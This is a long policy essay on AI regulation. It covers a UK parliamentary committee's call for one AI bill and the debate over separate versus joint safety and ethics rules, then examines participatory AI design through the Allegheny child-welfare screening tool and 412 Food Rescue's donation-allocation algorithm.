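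The two kinds of law also give ordinary people different roles. Someone who loses a job because of an automated score can complain about that decision and may receive a remedy. Someone who lives near a laboratory that an AI-assisted attacker might target has not yet been harmed, so only the state or an employee is likely to know enough to act. This is why catastrophic risk laws rely on disclosure and whistleblowers, but it doesn't explain why developers should have to disclose so little about discrimination.

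### The British committee's single bill

The Labour government first planned a narrow law. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reports that companies would have had to submit large models to the AI Security Institute for testing. Ministers postponed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June 2025 Kyle was planning a "comprehensive" bill for the next session of Parliament, but the government had not introduced it by autumn 2026.

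On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, called for one AI bill covering every sector. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says that existing laws mostly apply when somebody uses an AI system, so they place responsibility on the user and not on the designer. It also says that regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop the release, and that developers' cooperation with the AI Security Institute is voluntary. The committee thought people from minority groups were especially at risk.

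Its proposals cut across the usual division. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the bill would

- ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques, along with the development of AI powerful enough to escape human control;
- require official approval before anyone supplied or used a system that posed a high risk to human rights;
- make developers give the organisations using their systems enough information to check them;
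- tell people when AI significantly affects them, and give them enough information to challenge automated decisions.

The committee could put all this in one bill because it treated both kinds of harm as threats to human rights. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the committee's report covers biased training data, people who never learn that AI helped decide their case, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

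Even so, the committee proposed dividing the work between two bodies. A new regulator would handle complaints, approve high-risk uses, withdraw dangerous products and order remedies at a cost individuals could afford. The AI Security Institute would continue separately, with legal powers and a right to test powerful new models. A company whose general-purpose model ended up in a hiring tool might have to deal with both. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, has also introduced a bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. He evidently sees a use for a narrower law alongside a comprehensive one.

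Several existing regulators doubted that Britain needed new arrangements for regulating AI. At least 13 regulators already have some responsibility for it. When the committee questioned regulators in February 2026, they said the main obstacles were money and coordination, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not consider the problems AI poses for privacy "insurmountable under the current legislation". Regulators have an interest in keeping their own powers, but they also know what resources they have, and a new law would achieve little without the money to enforce it.

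Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, add that one regulator might not understand fields as different as medicine and law, and that a new act would take too long to help with present harms. The first problem seems manageable if the new body works with existing regulators, as they suggest. The delay is a good reason to use current law in the meantime, but not to avoid drafting a better one.

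The government had until 14 November 2026 to reply. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed "with no commitments".

Ministers have moved faster on security. In October the AI minister promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He also mentioned deepfake fraud and fake nude images, so his concerns went beyond catastrophe. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told ITPro that the plans placed no obligation on AI developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Soon afterwards the government proposed a clause in its cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith,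 2026).

The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government gave the AI Security Institute another £120 million the same month. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four guardrails he wants other countries to accept. They cover control, openness about risks, independent checks and public confidence that AI does good, but they don't mention discrimination by name.

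### Should the rules be separate or joint?

The main argument for separate rules is that safety and ethics problems require different evidence and expertise. To show that a hiring tool discriminates, an investigator needs thousands of decisions about real people. To show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers have to try to get that help from it before release, and they can't publish everything they learn. Few people are qualified to do both. The remedies also differ, because a court can compensate a rejected applicant but can't undo a pandemic.

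Narrow discussions can also be more productive. Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, argues that people at broad summits often talk past each other because "safety" covers so many risks. He recommends specialised meetings on subjects such as the fairness of algorithms or privacy rules for training data, where agreement should be easier, and wants wider talks to use their results. The broad approach has political drawbacks too, as the dispute over "woke AI" showed. Wang describes a 2023 American executive order that covered civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons together. President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office.

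The main argument for joint rules is that the same system often causes both kinds of harm, and its developer holds the training data, test results and records that every investigator needs. Suppose an auditor takes six weeks to get access to a model and learn how it works, two weeks to test it for dangerous abilities and two weeks to test it for bias. A joint audit would take ten weeks, compared with 16 for two separate ones. Auditors who run both tests might also notice when a fix for one problem makes the other worse, as when a stricter filter blocks more harmless messages from one group.

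Joint rules would also help people who don't know whom to ask. A woman who suspects that software rejected her loan application shouldn't have to work out which of 13 regulators is responsible, or whether her problem counts as a safety issue. She needs one place to complain and an official who can demand records from both the bank and the developer.

These arguments don't really conflict, because they apply to different parts of the job. Specialists should run separate tests, and the law can offer different remedies for discrimination and catastrophe. But regulators could share access to models, incident reports and a single point of contact for complaints. The committee's plan comes fairly close to this, provided the new regulator can see the AI Security Institute's findings. Secrecy could make that difficult, because the institute works with the intelligence services, and companies may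 share less with it if they expect an equality regulator to read the results.

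## Who counts as affected by an AI system, and how much say can they have?

Lawmakers who give people a right to complain about an AI system, or to take part in decisions about it, first have to decide who gets that right. Counting only the system's users leaves out many of the people it can hurt, but counting everyone with some connection to it may leave the group without a limit. Philosophers have not found a rule that picks out the right group for every decision. The case for giving affected people a hearing is stronger than the case for giving all of them a vote, and most published "participatory" AI projects have offered only a hearing.

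### A tool that scores families

Since 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. When someone reports a family, the tool uses county records, such as a child's earlier stays in foster care, to estimate the risk that the child will end up in foster care if the county investigates. It gives this risk as a score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores the default is to investigate, although a supervisor can override it (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*).

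There are two common ways to classify the people involved. Value sensitive design, a method of building technology around people's values, separates direct stakeholders, who interact with a system, from indirect ones, whom it affects without any interaction. Organisational researchers instead separate primary from secondary stakeholders. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, apply this distinction to AI. Primary stakeholders are those a system clearly and directly affects. Secondary stakeholders influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. For the screening tool, the two classifications give different results:

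| People | Their connection to the tool | Value sensitive design | Organisational research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call screeners and supervisors | They see the score and decide whether to investigate | Direct | Primary |
| The county agency | It runs the tool and is responsible for the results | Direct | Primary |
| Caseworkers who investigate | They visit the families that screeners select, but are not supposed to see the score | Indirect | Primary |
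| Parents and children | They may face an investigation and separation, or miss out on help | Indirect | Primary |
| People whose records trained the tool | Their history influences other families' scores | Indirect | Secondary |

One person can belong in several rows. A mother whose old case helped train the tool is a secondary stakeholder, but she becomes a primary one if somebody reports her again.

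Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 secondary stakeholders: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. They argue that to participate meaningfully, people must be informed, then consent, and then have some power over the outcome. One volunteer moderator knew that her online community's posts were training language models, but she could withdraw only by leaving the community. A paid moderator had agreed to "slightly challenging" work and then had to watch videos of the war in her home country. She did not realise that her work was training an AI system. By contrast, a mental health specialist who labelled data for an AI company could refuse any session she found too distressing.

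A sample of twelve people, recruited partly through activists' mailing lists, can't show how common these problems are. But families in Allegheny County's database may have even less choice than the volunteer moderator, because it covers people who receive county services, and staying out of it could mean going without help.

### The all-affected principle

Many political philosophers have defended the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it. It appeals to the idea that people should govern themselves. It also seems to solve the boundary problem, the question of who belongs to the group that decides. The group can't settle this by voting, because it would first have to know who could vote.

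In 2007 the political philosopher Robert Goodin showed that the principle is circular in a similar way. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains the argument with a choice between two options that affect different people. Suppose Allegheny County can pay for either the screening tool or home visits to new parents. Buying the tool would affect families with high scores, while paying for visits would affect the new parents who receive them. So if only people affected by the final decision may vote, nobody can know who they are until the vote is over.

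Including everyone whom either option could affect would still leave out people affected by the choice of those two options. The county could have spent the money on roads or given it to another country, and once every possible use of the money counts, the group includes everyone. Goodin accepted this conclusion. He wrote that ideally almost every person on Earth would be able to vote on almost any decision, wherever it was made. He admitted that this was impractical but wanted institutions to come as close to it as they could. Lagerspetz replies that we then can't use the principle to draw any actual boundary. The fact that the whole world can't vote on Pittsburgh's child welfare system doesn't mean that the United States should vote on it rather than the county.

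Goodin also thought that including too many people does no harm, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz objects that real voters often act on prejudice or trivial interests. Even random votes can overturn the affected group's choice. Suppose a decision affects 1,000 people, who vote 600 to 400 in favour, and a million others toss coins. The margin among the million has a standard deviation of √1,000,000, or 1,000 votes, five times the affected group's margin of 200. The affected group's choice would win only about 58% of the time.

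Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes limiting the group to people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. Applied to Allegheny, this would exclude most of the world, because the county has no authority over child welfare anywhere else. It would still include people with very different stakes, such as a taxpayer who pays a few dollars and a mother who could lose her son. Lagerspetz points out that if being affected gives people a say, those with more at stake should apparently get more votes. Governments once used similar reasoning to give rich taxpayers extra votes. Lagerspetz defends a weaker principle, that a decision with a significant effect on someone's life usually gives that person a right to be heard.

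### Worldwide systems and people nobody can ask

Hultin Rosenberg's limit, applied to companies, helps much less with a general-purpose model, because the developer can change how the model answers people in every country and can foresee many of the effects. Goodin makes a related point about states in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (ed. Bowman, 2022). He argues that voting with neighbours once made sense because neighbours had the most dealings with each other, but that people now regularly affect others far away.

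Considering each decision separately makes it easier to work out who is affected and consult them. A developer's choices could affect billions of people, including many who never use the model. A school deciding whether to use the same model for marking mainly affects its own pupils, parents and teachers. The school has a much better chance of finding and consulting these people, but it can't change how the developer trained the model.

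Some affected people can't take part at all. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023), a public-sector researcher said that children were stakeholders in a project but had no say because the law did not consider them capable of making decisions. Adults can speak for young children, but in a child-welfare case the parents' interests may conflict with the child's. Adults who grew up in foster care have relevant experience, but the system may have changed since then.

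Future generations can't authorise anyone to represent them. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, in a chapter of Bowman's collection, suggests "guardian angels" who would vote in their interests. Lagerspetz would call this representation without participation. Goodin's circularity problem also applies, since today's decisions partly determine who will be born. Arrhenius found that with such guardians, some versions of the all-affected principle lead to total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total well-being, so a rule about who should decide would also settle what they should choose.

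### How much influence?

Taking part can mean anything from attending a meeting to running a programme. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who wrote about American urban planning, ranked the forms of participation on a ladder with eight rungs. The lowest two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to win people over or correct their attitudes. The next three, which Arnstein called tokenism, are informing, consultation and placation. People may get information, give opinions or sit on a committee, but officials keep the power to decide. Citizens share or hold power only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

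For the screening tool, a leaflet explaining the score would count as informing, and a survey of parents would count as consultation. A board where both parents and officials had to approve any change would be a partnership. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page mentions community meetings during the tool's design. These would fall on the middle rungs at best unless they gave residents some control over the result.

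People can also have complete control over something unimportant, such as the colour of a screen. Delgado and colleagues therefore ask four questions about any project: why people are taking part, what they can influence, who they are and how they contribute. For each question they distinguish four levels of involvement. The county consults parents if it asks them to rank a list of rules for using the score, and includes them if officials discuss those rules with them. It collaborates with parents who help write the alternatives, and parents who also control the process own it. Delgado and colleagues do not claim that every project should aim for ownership.

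### What people could decide in 80 projects

Delgado and colleagues applied these questions to 80 research papers that described using participatory methods to design AI. Most of the projects only consulted people:

| What participants did | Projects (out of 80) |
|---|---|
| Influenced the user interface, such as how the system explains its output | 80 |
| Gave preferences or values, for example in surveys, interviews or role play | 68 |
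| Took part more than once | 18 |
| Helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influenced the model itself, such as the data it considers or its decision threshold | 8 |
| Stayed involved throughout the design process | 3 |
| Could rule out using AI | 0 |

Few projects shared important decisions. About one in ten let people influence the system's purpose, and the same number let them influence the model. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. In the other six, researchers worked through relationships with community groups.

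The zero in the last row partly reflects how Delgado and colleagues chose papers. They looked for projects that designed an AI system, so one that participants had stopped would probably not have qualified. People do sometimes reject AI. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) mentions parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, who organised and blocked an algorithm for predicting which children would enter the juvenile justice system.

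In seven workshops, Stapleton and colleagues asked 35 people directly whether child-welfare agencies should use predictive models. The participants were mostly caseworkers and parents whom agencies had investigated. Most opposed the current models because they thought these made existing problems worse. The researchers recruited many of the parents through an advocacy organisation, so the group may have been unusually critical. They also excluded anyone under 18, and only one participant was known to have been in foster care.

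Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers whose papers they had reviewed, who said they had to limit their plans because they lacked time and money. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time. Some had used substitutes for the affected people, such as teachers playing the part of children, or a model trained on participants' choices. Such a model can quickly go out of date. In one project on allocating resources, many participants first thought of their own neighbourhood but later gave more weight to factors such as poverty, so their early answers no longer matched their views.

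### Why involve affected people?

Affected people may know things that designers don't. Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025), in *Which Humans?*, warn that leaving caseworkers, foster youth and foster families out of the design of child-welfare systems can lead to decisions that harm children. In the workshops Stapleton and colleagues ran, participants suggested using data to evaluate child-welfare agencies, or to advise teachers when not to report a family. Designers can benefit from such knowledge without giving participants a vote, but they need people with varied experience, enough time to listen to them, and a willingness to change their plans.

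Another argument, based on fairness, is that people who bear the worst effects of a system should be able to protect themselves. According to Fortune (2023), Allegheny County said its tool had used data linked to disabilities because the data helped predict whether a child would be removed. By this argument, disabled parents should have a strong voice even though they are a minority. They would also need some power, such as a right to challenge a score or block the use of certain data.

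Participation may also make a decision more legitimate, so that people who dislike the result still have reason to accept it. On this argument, the group taking part should represent everyone the county governs, including people who never deal with the agency. Its members would need equal votes and a say in whether to use the tool at all, not just a chance to comment after officials have decided.

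One panel can't easily serve all of these purposes. Suppose 2% of adults have lost custody of a child, and a county picks 50 adults at random. The panel has a 36% chance (0.98<sup>50</sup>) of including no such parents. Adding ten of them would bring in their knowledge and strengthen their voice, but the panel would no longer represent the county. The county could instead let a representative panel vote and give the parents a separate right to object.

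### The case for elected or expert decision-makers

Valentini argues in *Who Should Decide?* that being affected by a decision doesn't in itself give someone a right to make it. Rejected suitors have no vote on whom someone marries, and job candidates don't sit on the hiring committee. She separates who should decide from how they should decide. The people in charge should usually consider the interests of everyone affected, but who should be in charge depends on the purpose of the institution. For example, a child-welfare agency could not protect children from their parents if parents could veto investigations of themselves.

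This is a convincing argument against giving parents control over their own cases, but a weaker one against giving them a say in the general rules. Parents can help decide which data a score should use without deciding whether to investigate anyone in particular.

Elected officials and experts also have some advantages over the people most affected. Officials are accountable to the whole county and can weigh parents' interests against those of children who can't vote. Experts can spend months studying error rates, but most parents don't have the time. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that full participation would mean people coming to the office to make every decision and having no life of their own.

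The results in Allegheny give this view some support. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children by 3.3 percentage points in the share of reports that led to an investigation, and by 1.7 points, or about half, in removals from home. Mistakes in both directions became less common for both groups. If these findings are right, a county that had followed the majority view in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops would have given up these improvements.

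However, two of the study's three authors were on the team that built the tool, and HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* reaches a much less favourable conclusion. Rittenhouse and colleagues also counted mistakes by checking whether children were later removed from home. If officials removed some children without good reason, the study would count the decisions to investigate those families as correct. Even if the tool narrowed the racial gap, people could still object to how it treats disabled parents, or think the county investigates too many families of every race.

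Leaving decisions to officials works better when the public can see what they do. The county says it does not share the score beyond call screening. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* describes a couple with disabilities, Lauren and Andrew Hackney, who learned that the agency used the tool while they were trying to regain custody of their daughter. Parents can hardly challenge a score they have never seen, and voters can't easily judge how officials use it. A right to be heard would have to include a right to know that the tool was used.

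## How are people affected by one AI use involved?

A right to be heard is of little use until someone decides whom to invite, what to ask and what to do with the answers. There is no standard way to do this, and Delgado and colleagues found that participatory AI lacks a shared set of principles. But organisers face much the same choices in every project, and most of them came up at a food charity in Pittsburgh.

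412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and canteens. Its staff choose an organisation to receive each donation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe spending a year helping donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff design an algorithm to recommend where each donation should go. The participants had real influence over how the algorithm weighed need against distance, but no say in whether the charity should use an algorithm. The people who eat the food took no part. The main official rules and guidelines on assessing AI would have allowed the project to leave out both that question and those people.

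### Deciding what is still open

Organisers should first tell people which decisions they can still change. The earliest is whether to build anything. Mihalcea and colleagues recommend starting with the problem rather than assuming AI is the solution, and exploring possible answers with the people affected. Young, in *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People*, likewise wants affected communities to direct technology towards problems they have identified.

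At the charity 412 Food Rescue, each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations on a busy day, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the food. Nobody had planned this imbalance; dispatchers tended to choose organisations they remembered, often because they had recently sent food there. The charity had settled on an algorithm to address both problems before it recruited participants, so they never compared it with something simpler, such as a list of the organisations that had waited longest.

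There are good reasons to narrow the question this way. The charity knew its workload, and people find it easier to comment on a definite proposal than on an open-ended problem. Inviting people to debate whether to use AI also wastes their time if managers have already decided. But a narrow question gives opponents no chance to object to the project itself, so it works best when few people are likely to do so.

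The people running a project may also have their own reasons to build something. For *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) interviewed five researchers with experience of participatory AI, several of whom expected to produce a technical contribution because their careers depended on it. If a project ends with a decision not to use AI, such a researcher may have nothing to publish, but the project can still help the partner. One non-profit chose not to use its researchers' algorithm from day to day but benefited from their other work. Organisers could therefore agree at the start what would make them stop, and what help the partner would still get.

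### Mapping the people affected

A practical way to find stakeholders is to follow a single decision from start to finish. Suppose a supermarket offers 60 meals to 412 Food Rescue. A dispatcher picks a pantry, a volunteer gives up part of an afternoon, and the pantry's clients eat the food. Clients of the pantries the dispatcher didn't pick are also affected, although they will never hear about the donation.

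Such a list soon gets too long for everyone on it to take part. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, say that there is no formula for deciding which indirect stakeholders should come first. They suggest considering who has little voice in the design, who is most likely to suffer harm, and who might benefit in ways nobody intended. Pantry clients would rank high on the first two counts, but a supermarket manager who is mainly giving away food the shop can't sell would not.

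Lee and colleagues nevertheless left the clients out and had pantry staff speak for them. They explained that clients generally did not know where their food came from and so could not judge how an allocation rule would affect different groups. For privacy reasons, the charity also had no contact details for clients.

Clients were hard to contact, though pantries could have put up a notice. The argument about clients' knowledge is weaker. A client doesn't have to understand delivery routes to know that fresh food arrives on a day when she is at work, or that her family can't cook what the pantry hands out. Pantry staff may know this too, but they have their own interests, such as getting more deliveries at convenient times. Lee and colleagues said they would look for ways to include clients in later work.

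### Recruiting and paying people

Kim and colleagues studied how organisers found participants for 37 AI projects. Many projects used more than one method, so the counts for the different methods add up to more than 37.

| Where organisers found people | Projects | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations, such as charities, unions and universities | 22 | People may already trust the organisation | It misses people whom the organisation doesn't reach |
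| Public channels, such as social media, websites, posters and radio | 17 | It can reach strangers over a wide area | Those who respond may have more time or stronger opinions |
| Personal networks | 10 | People are more likely to reply | They may think much as the organisers do |
| Events, such as workshops and village meetings | 6 | People can ask questions before they agree | Only those who attend hear about the project |

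Researchers recruited the participants in 24 of the projects. In five, participants made the first contact, for example by asking researchers for help. Kim and colleagues looked for varied projects, so their counts show the range of methods better than they show how common each one is. The counts also can't show which method works best, because that would require knowing how many people each project approached and how many refused, which few researchers publish.

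All five researchers interviewed relied heavily on people they already knew. Contacting strangers had mixed results. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits, but no collaborations came of it. Another interviewee kept contacting strangers anyway, because otherwise "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". Kim and colleagues knew the researchers they interviewed, which may help explain why personal networks seemed so important.

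One interviewee left an entire group out of a study because getting permission to include it might have added years. In hindsight, the interviewee thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. That seems right if the purpose is to discover problems, since one person can point out something everyone else has missed, but it would be a mistake to treat those few people as representative of their group.

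412 Food Rescue emailed its contacts, and Lee and colleagues replied to people who offered to take part in the order they answered, while trying to include varied kinds of people and organisations. There were 23 participants: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a demographic survey had at least a bachelor's degree. Drawing names at random from the contact list might have produced a more typical group, but probably one less willing to attend four or five sessions over a year. Even among people who had offered to take part, eight stopped after the first session or two because their jobs or schedules changed.

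Lee and colleagues paid participants $10 an hour, while Kim and colleagues gave the AI researchers they interviewed a $50 gift card for an hour. The studies took place years apart, but organisers should have a good reason if they pay professional experts several times more than people with direct experience. Payment makes it easier for people with little money or free time to take part. One of Kim's interviewees said community organisations need money too, because their staff do much of the coordinating. Some people will distrust an unexpected offer of payment from a stranger, and others may worry that criticism will cost them future work. Organisers can reduce this worry by promising to pay the same amount whatever people say.

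### Choosing how to ask

The best way to collect people's views depends on what the organisers still need to find out.

| Method | What it does well | Main weakness | A question the food charity could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Bring out reasons, private worries and unexpected problems | They are slow, and a few people can't show how common a view is | What happens when a delivery comes late? |
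| Co-design workshops | Let people with different roles correct each other and work out a proposal | Confident or senior people can dominate | What should the dispatcher's screen show? |
| Scenario writing | Helps people think about harm before it happens | A vivid story may describe something unlikely | A pantry has had no food for two months. How did that happen? |
| Surveys | Collect comparable answers from many people cheaply | Organisers choose the questions, and can't easily follow up on answers | How far should volunteers drive to reach a poorer area? |

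Interviews can reveal what people leave out of written accounts. Kim and colleagues heard about refusals and failed partnerships that the interviewees had never described in their own papers. For the same reason, a charity might learn more by talking to a volunteer privately than in front of the volunteer's manager.

Scenario writing is useful early on, when there is no system to try out. *Designing for Proactive Accountability* (Katzman, Green and Dillahunt, 2026) describes workshops with Detroit's food sovereignty movement, which wants communities to control their own food supply. Participants used illustrated workbooks to anticipate how technology might affect that goal. Katzman and colleagues argue that technology is usually governed from the top down and in reaction to events, so marginalised communities have little power to address harm before it happens.

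A survey can include scenarios too. Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, asked 295 Americans to imagine uses of AI and their consequences. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and sought equal numbers from ten groups defined by ethnicity and age. Participants read about an AI system much like today's chatbots and a more capable one five to ten years away. They listed tasks for each and picked the one that AI would change most. They then described what might happen if developers built AI for that task, including if it was misused or failed, and if nobody ever built it. Finally, they said whether developers should build it.

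| Consequence | Most common kinds of answer |
|---|---|
| Benefits of developing the use | Saving people's time and effort or helping them grow (52.5%), economic gain (43.7%) |
| Harm from misuse | Social and psychological harm, such as manipulation (35.3%), economic harm (32.5%) |
| Harm from failure | Economic harm (33.6%), physical harm (29.8%) |
| Harm of not developing it | Wasted time and potential (32.9%), less access to information and help (26.1%) |
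| Benefits of not developing it | Human growth, such as learning skills and relying less on technology (43.4%), jobs and economic security (22.4%) |

Overall, 83% of participants wanted developers to go ahead with the use they had chosen. Participants had thought of the uses themselves, so this doesn't mean that 83% of Americans would approve of any particular system. Opposition was higher, at 28%, for uses that affected work.

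Mun and colleagues were surprised by which considerations best predicted the final answer. They put all the ratings on a common scale. In the table below, a positive number means that people who rated the consequence as larger were more likely to favour development.

| Consequence | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of not developing | +0.27 | 0.07 |
| Benefits of not developing | −0.20 | 0.06 |
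| Benefits of developing | +0.16 | 0.07 |
| Harm from failure | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Harm from misuse | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Mun and colleagues conclude that asking about a world without the technology gives a deeper understanding of people's opinions. The questions clearly add something, since both have sizeable coefficients even after accounting for the other ratings. But the evidence that they matter *more* is weak. The gap between 0.27 and 0.16 is about as large as its margin of error (roughly 0.1, assuming the two estimates are independent). Participants also answered the questions about not developing the technology just before giving their verdict, so those answers may have been fresher in their minds. The researchers accept that the order could have influenced people.

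The survey took a median of 25 minutes and paid $9.67 an hour, so it cost about $4 per person. GPT-4, a language model, saved time by sorting about three-quarters of the written answers into categories, but its agreement with human coders was only moderate on some questions. Most participants knew no more about their chosen task than the general public. For a specific use, organisers would do better to ask the same questions of people with experience of it. For instance, 412 Food Rescue could have asked pantry staff what they would gain and lose if dispatchers kept choosing by hand.

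### Turning views into requirements

A participant may say that food should go where people need it most, but a programmer needs to know how to measure need and how many extra minutes of driving it justifies. In many projects the designers on their own translate what participants say into such details. They can easily get it wrong, and participants may not recognise what they said in the result.

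In *ONION*, Makovska, Fletcher and Stoyanovich (2025) involve participants in designing the data model, which sets out what a database will record and how the items relate. This matters because software can't take account of something that nobody records. If a charity's database holds only a pantry's address, an algorithm can't take into account that most of the pantry's clients come from a poorer district across the river.

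Their method has five stages. Participants first describe the situation freely, then meet to tell stories and sketch how its parts fit together. Experts turn the sketches into a draft model, and participants check that the draft still means what they intended. Finally, the experts put the model into a standard form, and an outside specialist reviews it. If people reject the result of a stage, the group goes back at least one step. Makovska and colleagues tried this in three workshops on social and technical systems in Ukraine. They report that involving varied people produced richer models, but they describe these results as early. A few workshops also can't show that the method works better than ordinary interviews.

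Lee and colleagues reduced the need for translation by having each participant build a small model of their own judgement. The factors in these models came from earlier research on what the charity's stakeholders considered fair, which Lee, Kim and Lizarondo describe in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*. From the factors people had mentioned most often, the researchers kept those with reliable data:

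- travel time from the donor
- the number of clients the organisation serves
- poverty, income and access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood
- the time since the organisation's last donation and the number of recent donations
- whether the food is a common type, such as bread, or a less common one, such as meat

### From pairs of pantries to a vote

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions on a computer. Each question described two imaginary recipients, and the participant chose which should get a donation. For example, one might be ten minutes away in a fairly prosperous area and the other 30 minutes away in a poor one.

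Software then looked for the weights that best explained the person's choices. With *x* standing for a recipient's values on the factors, the model for participant *i* gives the recipient a score by multiplying each value by that person's weight and adding up the results:

score<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) = β<sub>*i*1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>*i*2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …

The model allows for some inconsistency. On a suitable scale, the probability that the participant prefers recipient *x* to recipient *y* is

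*P*(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ(score<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) − score<sub>*i*</sub>(*y*))

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Suppose a volunteer gives poverty a weight of 2 and travel time a weight of −1, with both factors running from 0 to 1. A distant pantry in a poor area, with 0.8 for poverty and 0.5 for travel, scores 1.1. A nearby pantry in a richer area, with 0.3 and 0.1, scores 0.5. The difference is 0.6, so the model predicts that the volunteer would choose the distant pantry about 73% of the time.

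Participants who continued then wrote a scoring rule by hand, deciding how many points each factor should earn. Many then answered another 50 to 100 questions, because writing the rule had changed or clarified their views. Lastly, they compared their rule with a model that software had learned from their answers, without knowing which was which. Ten of the 15 who reached this stage chose the learned model, and five chose their own rule.

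Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of model on 50 new pairs. For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models matched an average of 83% of their choices and the handwritten rules matched 78%. The learned models' error rate of about one in six may not matter much in a vote among 23 models, but it would matter if a single model made decisions for one person.

A harder problem is that the two methods sometimes drew out different values. One dispatcher emphasised travel time when comparing pairs, which reminded her of her daily work, but favoured poorer areas when she wrote a rule. She chose the learned model because she found it more practical. A man who ran a shelter and food pantry made the opposite choice. His learned model matched 90% of his answers and his handwritten rule only 76%, but he thought that policy should come from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case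 reactions. Accuracy can't settle this, because it measures how well a model predicts a person's choices, and the man doubted that those choices were the right guide. Letting participants decide between the models, as Lee and colleagues did, seems the fairest solution.

For each new donation, all 23 models rank the eligible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. Participants also discussed how much weight each group's votes should have. All but one thought the groups should have different weights, and the final shares were averages of what they proposed. Dividing those shares by the number of models gives the influence of each person:

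| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

Each member of staff therefore had about five times as much influence as each recipient organisation. With equal votes, the three staff would have had 13% between them. Participants thought staff deserved more because they ran the operation and understood all of it, while donors had no further role once the food had left the building. These reasons are sensible, but staff cared much more than other groups about travel time and the date of the last donation, so giving them nearly half the vote moved the algorithm towards their priorities.

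### What the vote changed

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm by replaying 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and comparing its choices with those of the dispatchers.

| Result | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to any organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
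| Gini index (0 means all organisations get the same, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the areas receiving donations | 18.3% | 21.6% |

They report that the algorithm did this without hurting efficiency, which they define by how far each donation travels. This is plausible because dispatchers, if they had been choosing from memory, had probably overlooked many organisations that were just as close.

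However, little of the improvement in evenness came from the participants' judgement. When Lee and colleagues had a computer pick recipients at random, the Gini index fell to 32, lower than under the algorithm. The participants' models added a preference for poorer areas with worse access to food, while also taking distance into account. An even spread is also not always fair. One participant's after-school programme served 20 people a month and another's food pantry served 500, so giving each the same number of donations would leave the pantry with far less for each client.

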